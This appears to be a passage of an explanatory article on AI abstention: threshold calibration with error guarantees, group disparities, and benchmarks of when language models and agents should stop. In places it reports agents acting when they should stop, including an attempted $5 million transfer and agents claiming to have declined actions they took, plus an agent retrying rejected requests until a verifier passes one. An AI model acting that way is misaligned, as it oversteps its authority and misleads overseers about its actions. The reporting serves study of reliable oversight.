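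The judge first answers "True" or "False" from its own knowledge. The system measures uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities the judge assigns to those two words, which is highest when the two probabilities are equal. If the uncertainty is at or below a first threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise the system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the judge's instructions and asks again. The second verdict stands if its uncertainty is at or below a second threshold. If not, the system abstains and flags the case for human review.

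To calibrate both thresholds, Badshah and colleagues ran every labelled question through both stages. For each pair of thresholds, they counted the verdicts that would stand and the errors among them, then calculated the upper bound. They chose the pair that kept the most verdicts, considering only pairs whose bound was within the target. For a pair fixed in advance, the bound remains valid despite the extra stage because the outcome for each question depends only on that question. Each verdict that stands therefore still has the same, independent chance of being wrong.

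The experiments used four sets of 2,000 questions each. Four small judges, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, assessed answers from two models. Each of 100 random splits used half of a set for calibration and the other half for testing, with δ = 0.05. The table gives the coverage of one judge, Qwen3-8B, on answers from a model of the same type.

| Question set | 20% target, no web search | 20% target, with web search | Same, corrected for trying many pairs | 10% target, with web search | Same, corrected |
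|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% | 63% | 1% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% | 4% | 0% |

Web search greatly raised coverage at a target error rate of 20%. The strictest target tested was 5%, which would still be too high for most safety-critical uses. At that target, no judge covered more than 21% of any question set when entropy measured its uncertainty, and most covered almost none. An uncertainty score trained to predict whether a verdict was correct raised Qwen3-8B's coverage of PopQA from zero to 71% at the 5% target, but its coverage of each of the other three sets was 2% or less with that score.

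Only part of the gain came from the evidence. When Badshah and colleagues ran the second stage with the space for search results left empty, coverage at the 20% target was still 57% on HotpotQA and 83% on TriviaQA, so the changed instructions alone seem to have made the judge's uncertainty more useful. The paper's text contradicts its own table here, giving 7% or less on HotpotQA for every comparison without retrieval. The search results increased uncertainty on 14% to 29% of questions, depending on the set, so the second stage needs its own threshold.

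### The cost of choosing the best threshold

The corrected columns in that table account for the system's choice among many pairs of thresholds. The bound holds for any one pair chosen in advance, but the system picks the best of up to a million, since 1,000 calibration questions can supply 1,000 candidate values for each threshold. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of pairs. With a million pairs, δ falls from 0.05 to 0.00000005, and the number of error-free verdicts needed for a 5% target rises from 59 to 328.

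Badshah and colleagues used the uncorrected thresholds for their main results, so the proof does not cover them. They report that error, averaged over splits, stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set. This is encouraging, but the average does not show how often a single calibration met the target, which is what the 95% refers to. They also argue, reasonably, that the correction is too severe because neighbouring thresholds select almost the same questions. The coverage a valid method could reach lies somewhere between the two sets of columns.

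Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids having to divide δ among them. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts with the strictest threshold and moves towards more lenient ones, stopping as soon as the upper bound on the error rate exceeds the target. The procedure can end on an unsafe threshold only if it wrongly passes the first unsafe one it tests. The chance of that is at most δ, however many thresholds come later. The starting threshold must have enough verdicts to pass the test. With a 10% target and δ = 0.1, it needs at least 22, even if none of them is wrong.

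The judges predict which of two texts people would prefer, and a judgment counts as an error if it disagrees with the majority of human annotators. A cheap model judges each pair first. Whenever a model's confidence is too low, the pair goes to a stronger one, and if the strongest is also unsure, the system abstains. For summaries of online posts, the target was 90% agreement with δ = 0.1, and each of 1,000 trials used 500 labelled pairs for calibration.

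| Method | Coverage | Trials that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, with its confidence taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, with the threshold tuned to the sample and no margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three models in sequence, with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

A threshold that only just meets the target on the sample misses it on new cases about half the time. Adding the margin raised the success rate to the guaranteed 90%. Coverage was only two points lower, partly because Jung and colleagues also used a better confidence score, which they computed by showing the model examples of different annotators' choices and averaging its predictions.

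### When the assumptions fail

These guarantees hold only if the calibration cases are independent and come from the same distribution as future cases, the labels are correct, and the verifier does not change. In practice, any of these conditions can fail.

Suppose a hospital has 2,995 error-free verdicts on drug orders from 300 patients, with about ten near-identical orders each. If the verdicts on one patient's orders are always right or wrong together, the hospital has only 300 independent cases. The upper limit on the error rate is then about one in a hundred instead of one in a thousand.

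The bound limits how often the verifier disagrees with the labels, which may themselves be wrong. Badshah and colleagues had a language model produce the labels by comparing each answer with a reference answer. When they required an exact text match instead, the coverage of their largest judge on NQ-Open at a 15% target fell from 56% to zero, because correct answers in different words now counted as wrong. Labels can also make a verifier look too good. If the verifier and the labellers make the same mistake on 1% of the verdicts, the verifier can agree with every label and still be wrong 1% of the time, however large the sample.

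Badshah and colleagues say that any change to the judge, the model it judges or the task also requires a new calibration. Web search results change on their own, so they repeated their searches on two question sets about three months later. Fewer than half of the pages in the top results were the same, but error rates stayed below the targets and coverage changed by at most six points. Jung and colleagues calibrated on texts from some chatbots and tested on texts from others, and still met their targets in over 90% of trials. Both shifts were mild, with new cases about as hard as the old ones.

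A change in the mix of cases can be more harmful. For example, a verifier might have an error rate of 0.05% on routine cases, which make up 99% of its verdicts, and 5% on unusual cases, which make up the other 1%. Its selective risk is just under 0.1%. If unusual cases grow to 20% of the verdicts, selective risk rises to about 1%, even though the error rate on each kind of case is unchanged.

### Errors concentrated in one group

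An overall error rate can also hide a high error rate for one group of patients or users, even when the distribution of cases doesn't shift. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that abstention can widen the gap in error rates between groups. They studied five image and text datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the right answer.

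In one set of chest X-rays, the task is to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose condition may still be undiagnosed. The model can be highly confident in these errors, so a stricter threshold does not reliably remove them.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the model abstained more, but results varied for the group with the lowest accuracy. That group's accuracy fell in a task on hair colour in photographs, and on the X-rays it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. In a task on whether one sentence follows from another, answering only 50% of cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next group's rose from 77% to 95%.

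Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to perform about equally well on every group before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy for all groups. This training requires a group label for each example, which developers often lack.

An operator can also calibrate each group separately, but this requires more labelled cases and protects only the groups that have been defined. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand in all of ten groups, the operator needs about 5,300 error-free verdicts per group, or 53,000 in total.

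### Inputs that respond to the verifier

An AI agent whose payment request is rejected may reword it and try again. Suppose each version of an unsafe request has an independent 1% chance of being accepted. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. In a calibration sample where every request appeared only once, the acceptance rate for unsafe requests would have been about 1%. The agent doesn't need to intend any deception; it only needs to keep retrying.

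Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, give a guarantee that allows for such reactions. Their method, Selective Strong Verification, combines a check that needs few resources and returns a score with a more resource-intensive one whose answer they take as correct, such as inspection by a person. It accepts a response if the score is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the score is below a lower one, and uses the second check if the score is in between. Unlike the method of Jung and colleagues, which fixes its thresholds in advance and may end by abstaining, Selective Strong Verification keeps adjusting its thresholds, settles every doubtful case with the second check, and has separate targets for false acceptances and false rejections.

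The method also sends a random share of the confident cases to the thorough check, because errors among them would otherwise go undetected. Whenever that check finds a wrong response, the upper threshold rises if the response's initial score was above it and falls otherwise. With a target of 1%, the upward step is 99 times the downward step (after adjusting for how likely each case was to be checked), so the steps balance when 1% of wrong responses score above the threshold.

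In one test, a language model solved small Sudoku puzzles step by step. With a strong but resource-intensive check on every step, it solved 44.2% of the puzzles and used 5.32 of these checks per puzzle. With Selective Strong Verification at 1% targets, it solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle. With only the weak check, which uses fewer resources, it solved 33.6%.

Because the proof makes no assumption about where the responses come from, its guarantee has a wide margin. After 10,000 wrong responses, with 10% of confident cases checked at random and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed limit on false acceptances is more than nine percentage points above the target. Narrowing the largest part of that margin to a tenth of a percentage point would take almost 90 million wrong responses. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all rounds, so the errors may be concentrated in one kind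 of case or one week.

### Guarantees at every moment

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, want an error limit that holds throughout deployment. Their example is a hospital whose question-answering model is updated every week. At most 5% of released answers may fail a rule-based check of doses, contraindications and guideline citations, and an early cluster of failures counts as a breach even if the yearly average is within the limit.

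The method keeps a running score for each of 15 candidate thresholds. Each score starts at 1 and changes like a gambler's winnings. Every answer that the threshold would release multiplies the score by 1 + λα if it passes the check and by 1 − λ(1 − α) if it fails, where α is the permitted failure rate and λ is the stake. If the true failure rate is at or above α, the score does not grow on average, and Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of it *ever* reaching 1/δ is at most δ. The operator can therefore inspect the score after every answer, whereas the Clopper–Pearson bound holds for one look at a sample of fixed size. The method certifies a threshold once its score is high enough, and releases answers using the most lenient certified threshold.

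With α = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and 15 thresholds, the algorithm certifies a threshold only when its score reaches 600. At the largest stake allowed, each pass multiplies the score by about 1.026 and each failure halves it. Certification therefore takes 247 passes in a row, and one failure cancels the gain from about 27 passes. The algorithm's usual rule sets smaller stakes, so certification takes about 2,300 passes in a row. Testing a single threshold only once would take 59 passes in a row. The experiments shorten the wait by giving the algorithm labelled cases before release begins.

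Khosravi and Huo replayed eight sets of medical, legal, financial and other questions in 480 streams, and the failure rate among released answers never exceeded the target. They also reordered medical and mathematical questions in 16 ways designed to make a threshold fail. Three methods with thresholds fixed in advance, including conformal risk control, exceeded the target at some point in 4, 4 and 7 of the 16 orderings. Conformal Selective Acting never exceeded it, but released no answers in 9 of the orderings. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes it as the only method that both stayed within the target and released answers in every setting.

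With probability 1 − 2δ, the failure rate stays below α plus a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers. This guarantee assumes that the model and its confidence score change only between answers, and that a more lenient threshold never has a lower failure rate, which rules out inversion zones. In the basic version, certificates are permanent, so a safe threshold must also stay safe, a condition that a sudden shift can violate. A second version cancels all certificates at set intervals, and regaining them takes roughly 100 to 400 answers each time. Its guarantee depends on conditions not worsening too much between cancellations.

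The method also requires running the rule-based check on every answer, including withheld ones, although a variant checks only a random share. If the hospital can get the check's result before releasing an answer, it can block the failures and has little need for a certificate. The method is more useful when the result comes later. The check defines what counts as an error, so a wrong diagnosis passes if it breaks no rule about doses, contraindications or citations.

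## Could a good enough model make abstention unnecessary?

The guarantees in the previous section come from adjusting how often a verifier of fixed ability abstains. A more capable verifier makes fewer errors even without abstaining. If it makes few enough, its abstentions may do more harm than the errors they prevent, and its operators could let it decide every case.

### The argument from capability

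Chow's rule supports this argument. If *q*, the chance that the verifier's best verdict is wrong, is below the rule's threshold on every case, the verifier never needs to abstain. Deferring is worthwhile only when *q* exceeds the reviewer's chance of error by enough to justify the review. If the verifier is more accurate than the reviewer on every case, deferring is therefore never worthwhile, however high the stakes.

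Some apparent progress in abstention has come from classifiers getting better at answering. In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) examined classifiers with a built-in mechanism for abstaining, such as an extra output for "no answer". Their results suggest that these classifiers did well because training made them better at classifying, and that the mechanism itself contributed little.

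Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give a formula that separates the two effects. Let *r*₀ be the original model's error rate when it answers everything, and *c* the coverage after a change to the model or its abstentions. The new selective risk is

*r*₀/*c* − *G*ans − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) · *G*dis.

*G*ans is the net number of wrong answers that the change corrects, as a share of all answers given. *G*dis is the share of abstentions on which the original model would have been wrong. In the 10,000-case example, *r*₀ is 5%, *c* is 80% and *G*dis is 21% (420 of 2,000), so selective risk is 6.25% − 5.25% = 1%. A better model that corrects 40 of the remaining 80 errors lowers this risk to 0.5% while abstaining on the same cases.

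Zhang and colleagues trained three language models to answer factual questions correctly, with no reward for abstaining, and added a separate confidence score afterwards. At equal coverage, this training lowered selective risk in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.55 percentage points on average. Risk fell even though the training often made the models' own confidence a worse predictor of their errors.

### The bar rises with the stakes

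Suppose an error is 1,000 times as bad as a review, and the reviewer is always right. The verifier should defer any case on which *q*, the probability that its verdict is wrong, is above 0.1%. A verifier with 99% accuracy has an average *q* of 1%, ten times that threshold. If *q* were the same on every case, the verifier should defer them all.

Errors usually cluster, though. Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 cases, of which 8,000 are routine (*q* = 0.05%), 1,500 are unusual (*q* = 0.4%), and 500 are hard (*q* = 18%). It makes about 100 errors, 90 of them on the hard cases. The table compares it with a better verifier whose *q* is a tenth as large in each group.

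| Cost of an error, in reviews | Defer when *q* exceeds | Deferred at 99% accuracy | Deferred at 99.9% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 500 | 0 |
| 100 | 1% | 500 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 2,000 |

If operators respond to a better verifier by giving it higher-stakes decisions, it may defer as often as before, because a tenfold improvement in the verifier only offsets a tenfold increase in the stakes.

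If the reviewer is fallible, the accuracy required of the verifier stops rising with the stakes, because the error threshold for deferring can't fall below the reviewer's error rate. If the reviewer gets 2% of the hard cases wrong, the better verifier, which gets 1.8% wrong, should decide them itself however high the stakes. But to make abstention unnecessary, a verifier has to be more accurate than the reviewer on each kind of case, not just overall. Although a reviewer who is wrong on 3% of every group is less accurate overall than the original verifier, deferring the 500 hard cases to that reviewer would still cut the total from 100 errors to 25.

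Operators also need evidence that *q* is low enough. About 3,000 error-free verdicts can show that the average *q* is below 0.1%, but no sample can show that *q* is that low in each individual case.

### Five sources of error in choosing cases

A verifier may also abstain on the wrong cases. At coverage *c*, Rabanser and Papernot measure the shortfall as Δ(*c*), the accuracy that a perfect ranking would achieve minus the accuracy the verifier achieves. They prove an upper limit on this gap with five terms:

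Δ(*c*) ≤ noise + capacity + ranking + sampling + (optimisation and shift).

For a single case, let *p* be the probability that the decision is safe, and let *m* be the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is the chance that the best possible verdict is right. Let *s* be the chance that the verifier's verdict is right, so *s* is *p* if it accepts and 1 − *p* if it rejects. *K* is the set of cases the verifier judges, and *K*\* is a set of the same size containing the cases with the highest *s*. E stands for an average.

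| Term | Formula | Does a stronger model reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | E[1 − *m*] over *K* | No, if the inputs stay the same |
| Model capacity | E[*m* − *s*] over *K* | Yes |
| Ranking | E[*s*] over *K*\* − E[*s*] over *K* | Often |
| Finite samples | *C* · √(ln(1/δ)/*n*) | No; this takes more labelled cases |
| Optimisation and shift | ε_opt + ε_shift | Sometimes |

Label noise is the error that would remain if every verdict were the best possible one. Capacity measures how far the verifier's verdicts fall short of that. Ranking measures the accuracy lost when the confidence score selects the wrong cases for a verdict. A stronger model tends to improve the ranking as well, because a closer estimate of *p* also makes it easier to predict where the model will be wrong.

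In the sampling term, *n* is the number of test cases, δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails, and *C* is a constant. Halving this term takes four times as many cases. ε_opt is the difference between the model's training loss and the lowest it could have reached. Rabanser and Papernot bound ε_shift by the largest change the new conditions make to the average of any function in a chosen family. Broader training may reduce the number of unfamiliar cases, but it can't guarantee that conditions will stay within what the model has learned.

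The capacity formula in the table follows the paper's description of the term as the distance from the best possible classifier. The paper's printed formula, the average of |*s* − *p*|, doesn't measure this distance, because it is zero whenever the verifier accepts, however unsafe the decision. For example, if every decision has a 40% chance of being safe and the verifier accepts them all, the printed noise, capacity and ranking terms add up to 0.4, but the gap at low coverage is 0.6.

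The terms overlap even in the corrected formula. Noise and capacity over *K* sum to the selective risk, which is already at least as large as the gap, so adding the ranking term counts some errors twice. Measuring noise and capacity over *K*\* avoids this double counting whenever coverage is no higher than the verifier's overall accuracy.

In the 10,000-case example, the gap at 80% coverage is one percentage point, or 80 errors. Suppose ranking the cases by *s* would leave 50 errors, and the best possible verdicts on those same cases would leave 20. Then 30 errors come from ranking, 30 from capacity and 20 from noise. A stronger model could remove up to 60 of the 80. It would need more information to remove any of the other 20.

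Real attributions are less exact because nobody observes *p* directly. Rabanser and Papernot also acknowledge that one change can affect several terms. Their limit assumes that all errors are equally serious, so a small gap doesn't indicate how many of the remaining errors are false acceptances.

### Why rescaling confidence does not help

If recalibration keeps the cases in the same order, it doesn't change the risk-coverage curve, because the verifier still judges the same cases at any given coverage, such as the 80% with the highest scores. It can still change how many cases pass a fixed threshold.

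Temperature scaling divides a model's raw output for each class by a constant *T* before converting the outputs to probabilities. With only two verdicts, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)), where *d* is the difference between the two raw outputs. The confidence always increases with *d*, so scaling doesn't change how an accept-or-reject verifier ranks cases by confidence.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature *T* can change the order of cases ranked by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which one case has raw outputs of (−2, −3, −3) and another has (0, −0.1, −3). Their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512 at *T* = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at *T* = 3. Such reversals require closely matched outputs and rarely improve the ranking by much. Methods that group scores into a few bins can make the ranking worse, because they give every case in a bin the same score.

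*Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) used temperature scaling to recalibrate three networks that classify cells from cervical screening. The Brier score, which measures the error in stated probabilities, improved by 35% to 53%, while accuracy and the measure of how well the networks separated the classes stayed the same to four decimal places. The networks had been underconfident, so with a fixed threshold they would have abstained more often than necessary. Recalibration can raise coverage by removing those abstentions.

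Improving the ranking itself requires new information about where the model fails, such as disagreement among several models or the predictions of a second model trained to spot the first one's errors. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods of selective classification on 44 datasets and found that none was clearly best.

### What the experiments found

Rabanser and Papernot tested the decomposition mainly on image classifiers. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), gives the results for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table shows the gap in percentage points of accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage.

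| Network | Ordinary confidence | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8.6 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| WideResNet-50 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

Replacing the small network with ResNet-18 more than halved the gap. Moving to the larger WideResNet-50 reduced it almost no further, and averaging five networks helped more. Temperature scaling cut the small network's calibration error from 14.2% to 0.8% but barely changed its gap. Self-adaptive training, which adjusts uncertain labels during training and adds an "abstain" class, had a modest effect.

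To find out how much of the gap came from ranking, Rabanser and Papernot trained a second network to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features. If the second network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the ranking could be improved. On CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, the second network gained almost no advantage during training. On CIFAR-100 it gained a substantial advantage over ordinary and temperature-scaled confidence, and on photographs of car models it gained an even larger one. It improved little on the ensembles in any of the three sets.

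For noise, Rabanser and Papernot used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which show where human annotators disagree about an image. They compared the 10%, 25% and 50% of images with the most noise, and found that more noise consistently lowered accuracy across coverage levels. In a smaller experiment with Gemma 3, a language model with 4 billion parameters, the average gap on a broad set of exam questions was 10.7 points, ranging from 1.8 on the easiest quarter to 31.6 on the noisiest. But they sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed, so the noisiest quarter probably includes questions that were too hard for the model.

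A 12-billion-parameter version answered 74.5% of the exam questions correctly, compared with 59.6% for the smaller one, but its average gap was 8.2 points, only 2.5 points narrower.

Distribution shift widened the gap. On CIFAR-10, the average gap was 0.4 points for clean images and 10.6 points for images with the strongest level of blur, artificial snow and similar corruptions. Camelyon17 is a more realistic test, in which a classifier trained to detect cancer in tissue images is tested on images from a different hospital. The gap there was 8.1 points on familiar data and wider on the new hospital's images. In such conditions, the classifier can be confident but wrong, and so fail to abstain when it should.

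A better confidence score can help. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2026) rank cases by likelihood ratios, which compare how typical an input is of the model's correct answers with how typical it is of its errors. Their scores consistently outperformed existing ones when the inputs changed but the relation between inputs and answers did not.

### Facts the verifier does not have

The decomposition treats everything the inputs leave undecided as noise. That is accurate only while the inputs stay fixed.

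Suppose an AI agent is about to pay a $50,000 invoice, and an email says the supplier has changed its bank account. If 2% of such emails are fraudulent and look exactly like the genuine ones, the best possible model that sees only the email and the invoice will be wrong in 2% of the cases it accepts, an expected loss of $1,000 per payment. But the agent could call the number the company already has on file. If the call costs $10 and always settles the question, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 10/50,000, or 0.02%.

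The rule for calling the supplier is the same as the rule for deferring to a perfect reviewer, but the supplier's advantage is information rather than skill. The supplier's clerk may be far worse than the model at detecting fraud, yet knows whether the company changed banks. A stronger model that can call the supplier will therefore end up abstaining less often, although it may pause to check more often. Pugnana and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which abstained cases go to human experts or to models that use additional features too expensive to collect every time. The web-searching judge in the previous section worked on the same principle.

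It can be hard to know whether a fact is missing. The fraudulent emails may have unusual routing data that a weaker model didn't use. In that case, the apparent noise came from the weaker model's lack of capacity, and a stronger model would remove it without making a call. A history of errors doesn't show which explanation is right, and neither does human disagreement, since people may have overlooked the same clue.

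Some facts do not exist yet when a decision is due, such as whether a new drug causes a rare injury after ten years of use, or whether a software update will fail on an untried combination of devices. A better model may forecast these outcomes more accurately, and may also suggest a less risky way to learn them, for example by releasing the update to 1% of users and watching for failures. But the outcome becomes known only after somebody has acted, at least on a small scale.

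A better model can't resolve a dispute over which standard applies. Suppose two medical guidelines set maximum doses of 50 and 70 milligrams, and a doctor orders 60. Even if the verifier knows the patient's weight, history and test results, the order passes one guideline and fails the other. If 60% of the labellers follow the more permissive guideline, a well-trained model will report a 60% chance that the dose is safe. That number reflects disagreement among the labellers, not uncertainty about the patient. With more data, the model would only estimate the disagreement more precisely. The hospital has to choose which guideline applies, and then a simple rule can check the order.

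An organisation can also make a capable model uncertain on purpose. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender trains its model to be less confident about that group while still predicting the right answer, then sends those applicants through a burdensome review. The thesis proves that for a standard feed-forward network, someone can build a copy that behaves identically except in a chosen region of inputs, where they can change its confidence as they wish. An auditor can look for groups in which the model is right much more often than its confidence implies, if the audit data include those groups. A more capable model does not prevent this, because the lender benefits from the abstentions.

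### Why refusing can outlast deferring

A more capable model removes abstentions caused by misreading the available evidence, and access to more evidence removes many of the rest. Greater capability helps much less when nobody can yet observe the outcome, the standard is disputed, or nobody has authorised the action. It helps only partly with distribution shift, since a stronger model may handle more unfamiliar cases but still fail to recognise some that it can't handle.

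Deferring helps with the remaining uncertainty only if the next decision-maker is better placed to decide. A doctor usually isn't better placed than a more accurate verifier that has read the same record. A nurse who can examine the patient may be, and so may an official with the authority to settle a disputed standard. As models become more accurate and gain the ability to ask questions and take measurements themselves, there will be fewer people to whom it makes sense to defer.

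Abstaining is the best choice whenever holding the action back has a lower expected loss than either verdict, even if no better reviewer is available. Suppose the losses are the same as before, at 100 for a false acceptance, 5 for a false rejection and 1 for an abstention, and the best available evidence makes a decision 95% likely to be safe. The expected loss is then 5 for accepting, 4.75 for rejecting and 1 for abstaining. A reviewer with the same evidence and the same two verdicts would have an expected loss of at least 4.75, plus the loss from the review itself.

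A refusal stops the action just as a rejection does, but it can do less harm because it leaves the question open. After a wrong rejection, a patient may lose a suitable treatment or a programmer may search for a fault that doesn't exist. A refusal loses this advantage if nobody returns to the case.

Refusal can make a reviewer useful even if it is less accurate than the verifier. Suppose the verifier is wrong on 1% of cases and the reviewer on 5%, and their errors are independent. Handing cases to the reviewer would increase errors. But if both judge every case and the system refuses whenever they disagree, wrong verdicts fall to 0.05% of all cases, and the system refuses 5.9%. The benefit shrinks if both tend to make the same mistakes.

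All of this depends on having a safe state. Without one, abstaining may do more harm than either verdict. In that case, the verifier should choose the verdict with the lower expected loss, however uncertain it is.

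## Do stronger language models know better when to abstain?

A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, so it has less reason to abstain, but it may still fail to recognise when it should. Language models are prone to this because they can write a fluent answer to any question, including one that has no answer. Several studies have measured whether models get better at recognising when to abstain as their other abilities improve.

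### Questions that have no answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 language models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In their opening example, an owner whose dog needs 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, or have no agreed answer. The researchers made unanswerable maths and science problems by deleting everything before the final question in existing ones.

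A response counted as an abstention if it avoided a direct answer, for example by expressing doubt or pointing out what was missing. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions about well-known unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference to average recall.

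Training models to reason step by step made them worse at recognizing when to abstain. Two such models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, abstained 24% less on average than comparable models without that training. Letting them reason for longer generally improved their accuracy but reduced their abstention further. They sometimes expressed doubts in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

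These results are about a year and a half old, and the 24% figure comes from only two models. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, ranked fairly high. A model that abstained on everything would also score high on recall, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that models were usually right when they abstained.

More accurate models abstained more reliably on some tasks but not others. On the maths problems with missing information, models that solved more of the complete problems also abstained more reliably on the incomplete ones. But on questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, the more accurate models abstained less. A plausible reason is that working through a calculation exposes a missing number, whereas remembering a fact gives no sign that it is out of date.

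### Agents that should stop

An AI agent can do damage before it notices a problem. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe agents asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some cancelled the flight first, then found no suitable seat, leaving the user with no booking.

The benchmark consists of 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments, and the two versions in each pair differ in one detail. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that a document is the approved 2024 draft and then summarise it. In the version where it should stop, the official registry lists 2025 instead. An agent passes the pair only if it completes the first version and refuses or asks for clarification in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%.

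| Model | Passed when it should act | Passed when it should stop | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Passing one version barely predicts whether a model will pass the other, and the correlation within each model averaged −0.10. If the two were independent, the share of pairs passed would be roughly the product of the first two columns, or 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Liu and colleagues conclude that better task-solving alone will not close the gap between acting and stopping.

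The correlation supports that conclusion less than it seems to. An agent inclined to act passes more of the first versions and fails more of the second, which lowers the correlation even if skill helps with both. Adding the two pass rates is one way to separate how readily an agent acts from how well it tells the versions apart. An agent that ignored the details and acted on a fixed share of tasks could total at most 100%. Gemini 3 Flash totals 135%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 both total about 156%. The last two differ in how readily they act, but they seem about equally good at telling the versions apart.

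By this measure, some stronger models did improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped correctly 22 percentage points more often than Gemini 3 Flash and acted correctly about as often, so it was not merely more cautious. Across the Claude models, correct stopping rose by 13 points. In both families the later model also belongs to a larger tier, so the comparison can't show whether the gain came from size, newer training or both. OpenAI's GPT-5 series and the DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at stopping.

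The stakes also had little effect on whether the agents stopped. Under Chow's rule, a system should abstain more often when errors are more harmful, but the agents stopped correctly on 58.5% of tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of tasks that only involved providing information. Three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have stopped, and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

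When the reason to stop appeared partway through a task, 74% of the agents that failed to stop had received it in a tool's output but carried on. Agents stopped most often when they lacked a necessary tool and least often when two sources conflicted. In 2.6% of the runs in which an agent should have stopped, it took the action and then told the user that it had declined. Operators therefore need to check an agent's actions rather than rely on its account of whether it abstained.

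### How often the newest models guess

The models in that study are older than the leading ones of late 2026. For those, the best available evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of about 6,000 factual questions that Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, introduced. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which it defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions).

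The formula excludes correct answers. A rate of 59% means that when a model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and abstained the other 41%. The model's selective risk is usually much lower because that measure includes correct answers in the denominator.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in late October. The rate therefore differs by a factor of about fifteen among the leading models, and a model that knows nearly as much as any other can still guess often.

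A low rate does not show that a model can answer many questions correctly, either, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. On the leaderboard that Artificial Analysis published in September, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

The hallucination rate is more informative when combined with accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate as of September, and GPT-6 Astra 63% accuracy and a 51% hallucination rate. The other figures below are derived from these.

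| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 63 |
| Wrong | 7.5 | 18.9 |
| Abstained | 42.5 | 18.1 |
| Coverage | 57.5% | 81.9% |
| Selective risk | 13% | 23% |

The firm's overall index adds one point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. The two models score almost the same, at 42 and 43. If the index subtracted nine points for each wrong answer instead of one, Argon would score about −18 and Astra about −107. Both would then score lower than a model that never answered, unless their operators could make them abstain more.

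The table does not show that Argon is better at choosing when to abstain, because the two models answer different shares of the questions. If GPT-6 Astra withheld half of its answers at random, its hallucination rate would fall from 51% to about 14%, slightly below Argon's, but its selective risk would still be 23% and it would be no better at recognizing its own errors. To compare how well the models choose when to abstain, a tester would need each model's risk-coverage curve, or at least their error rates at the same coverage.

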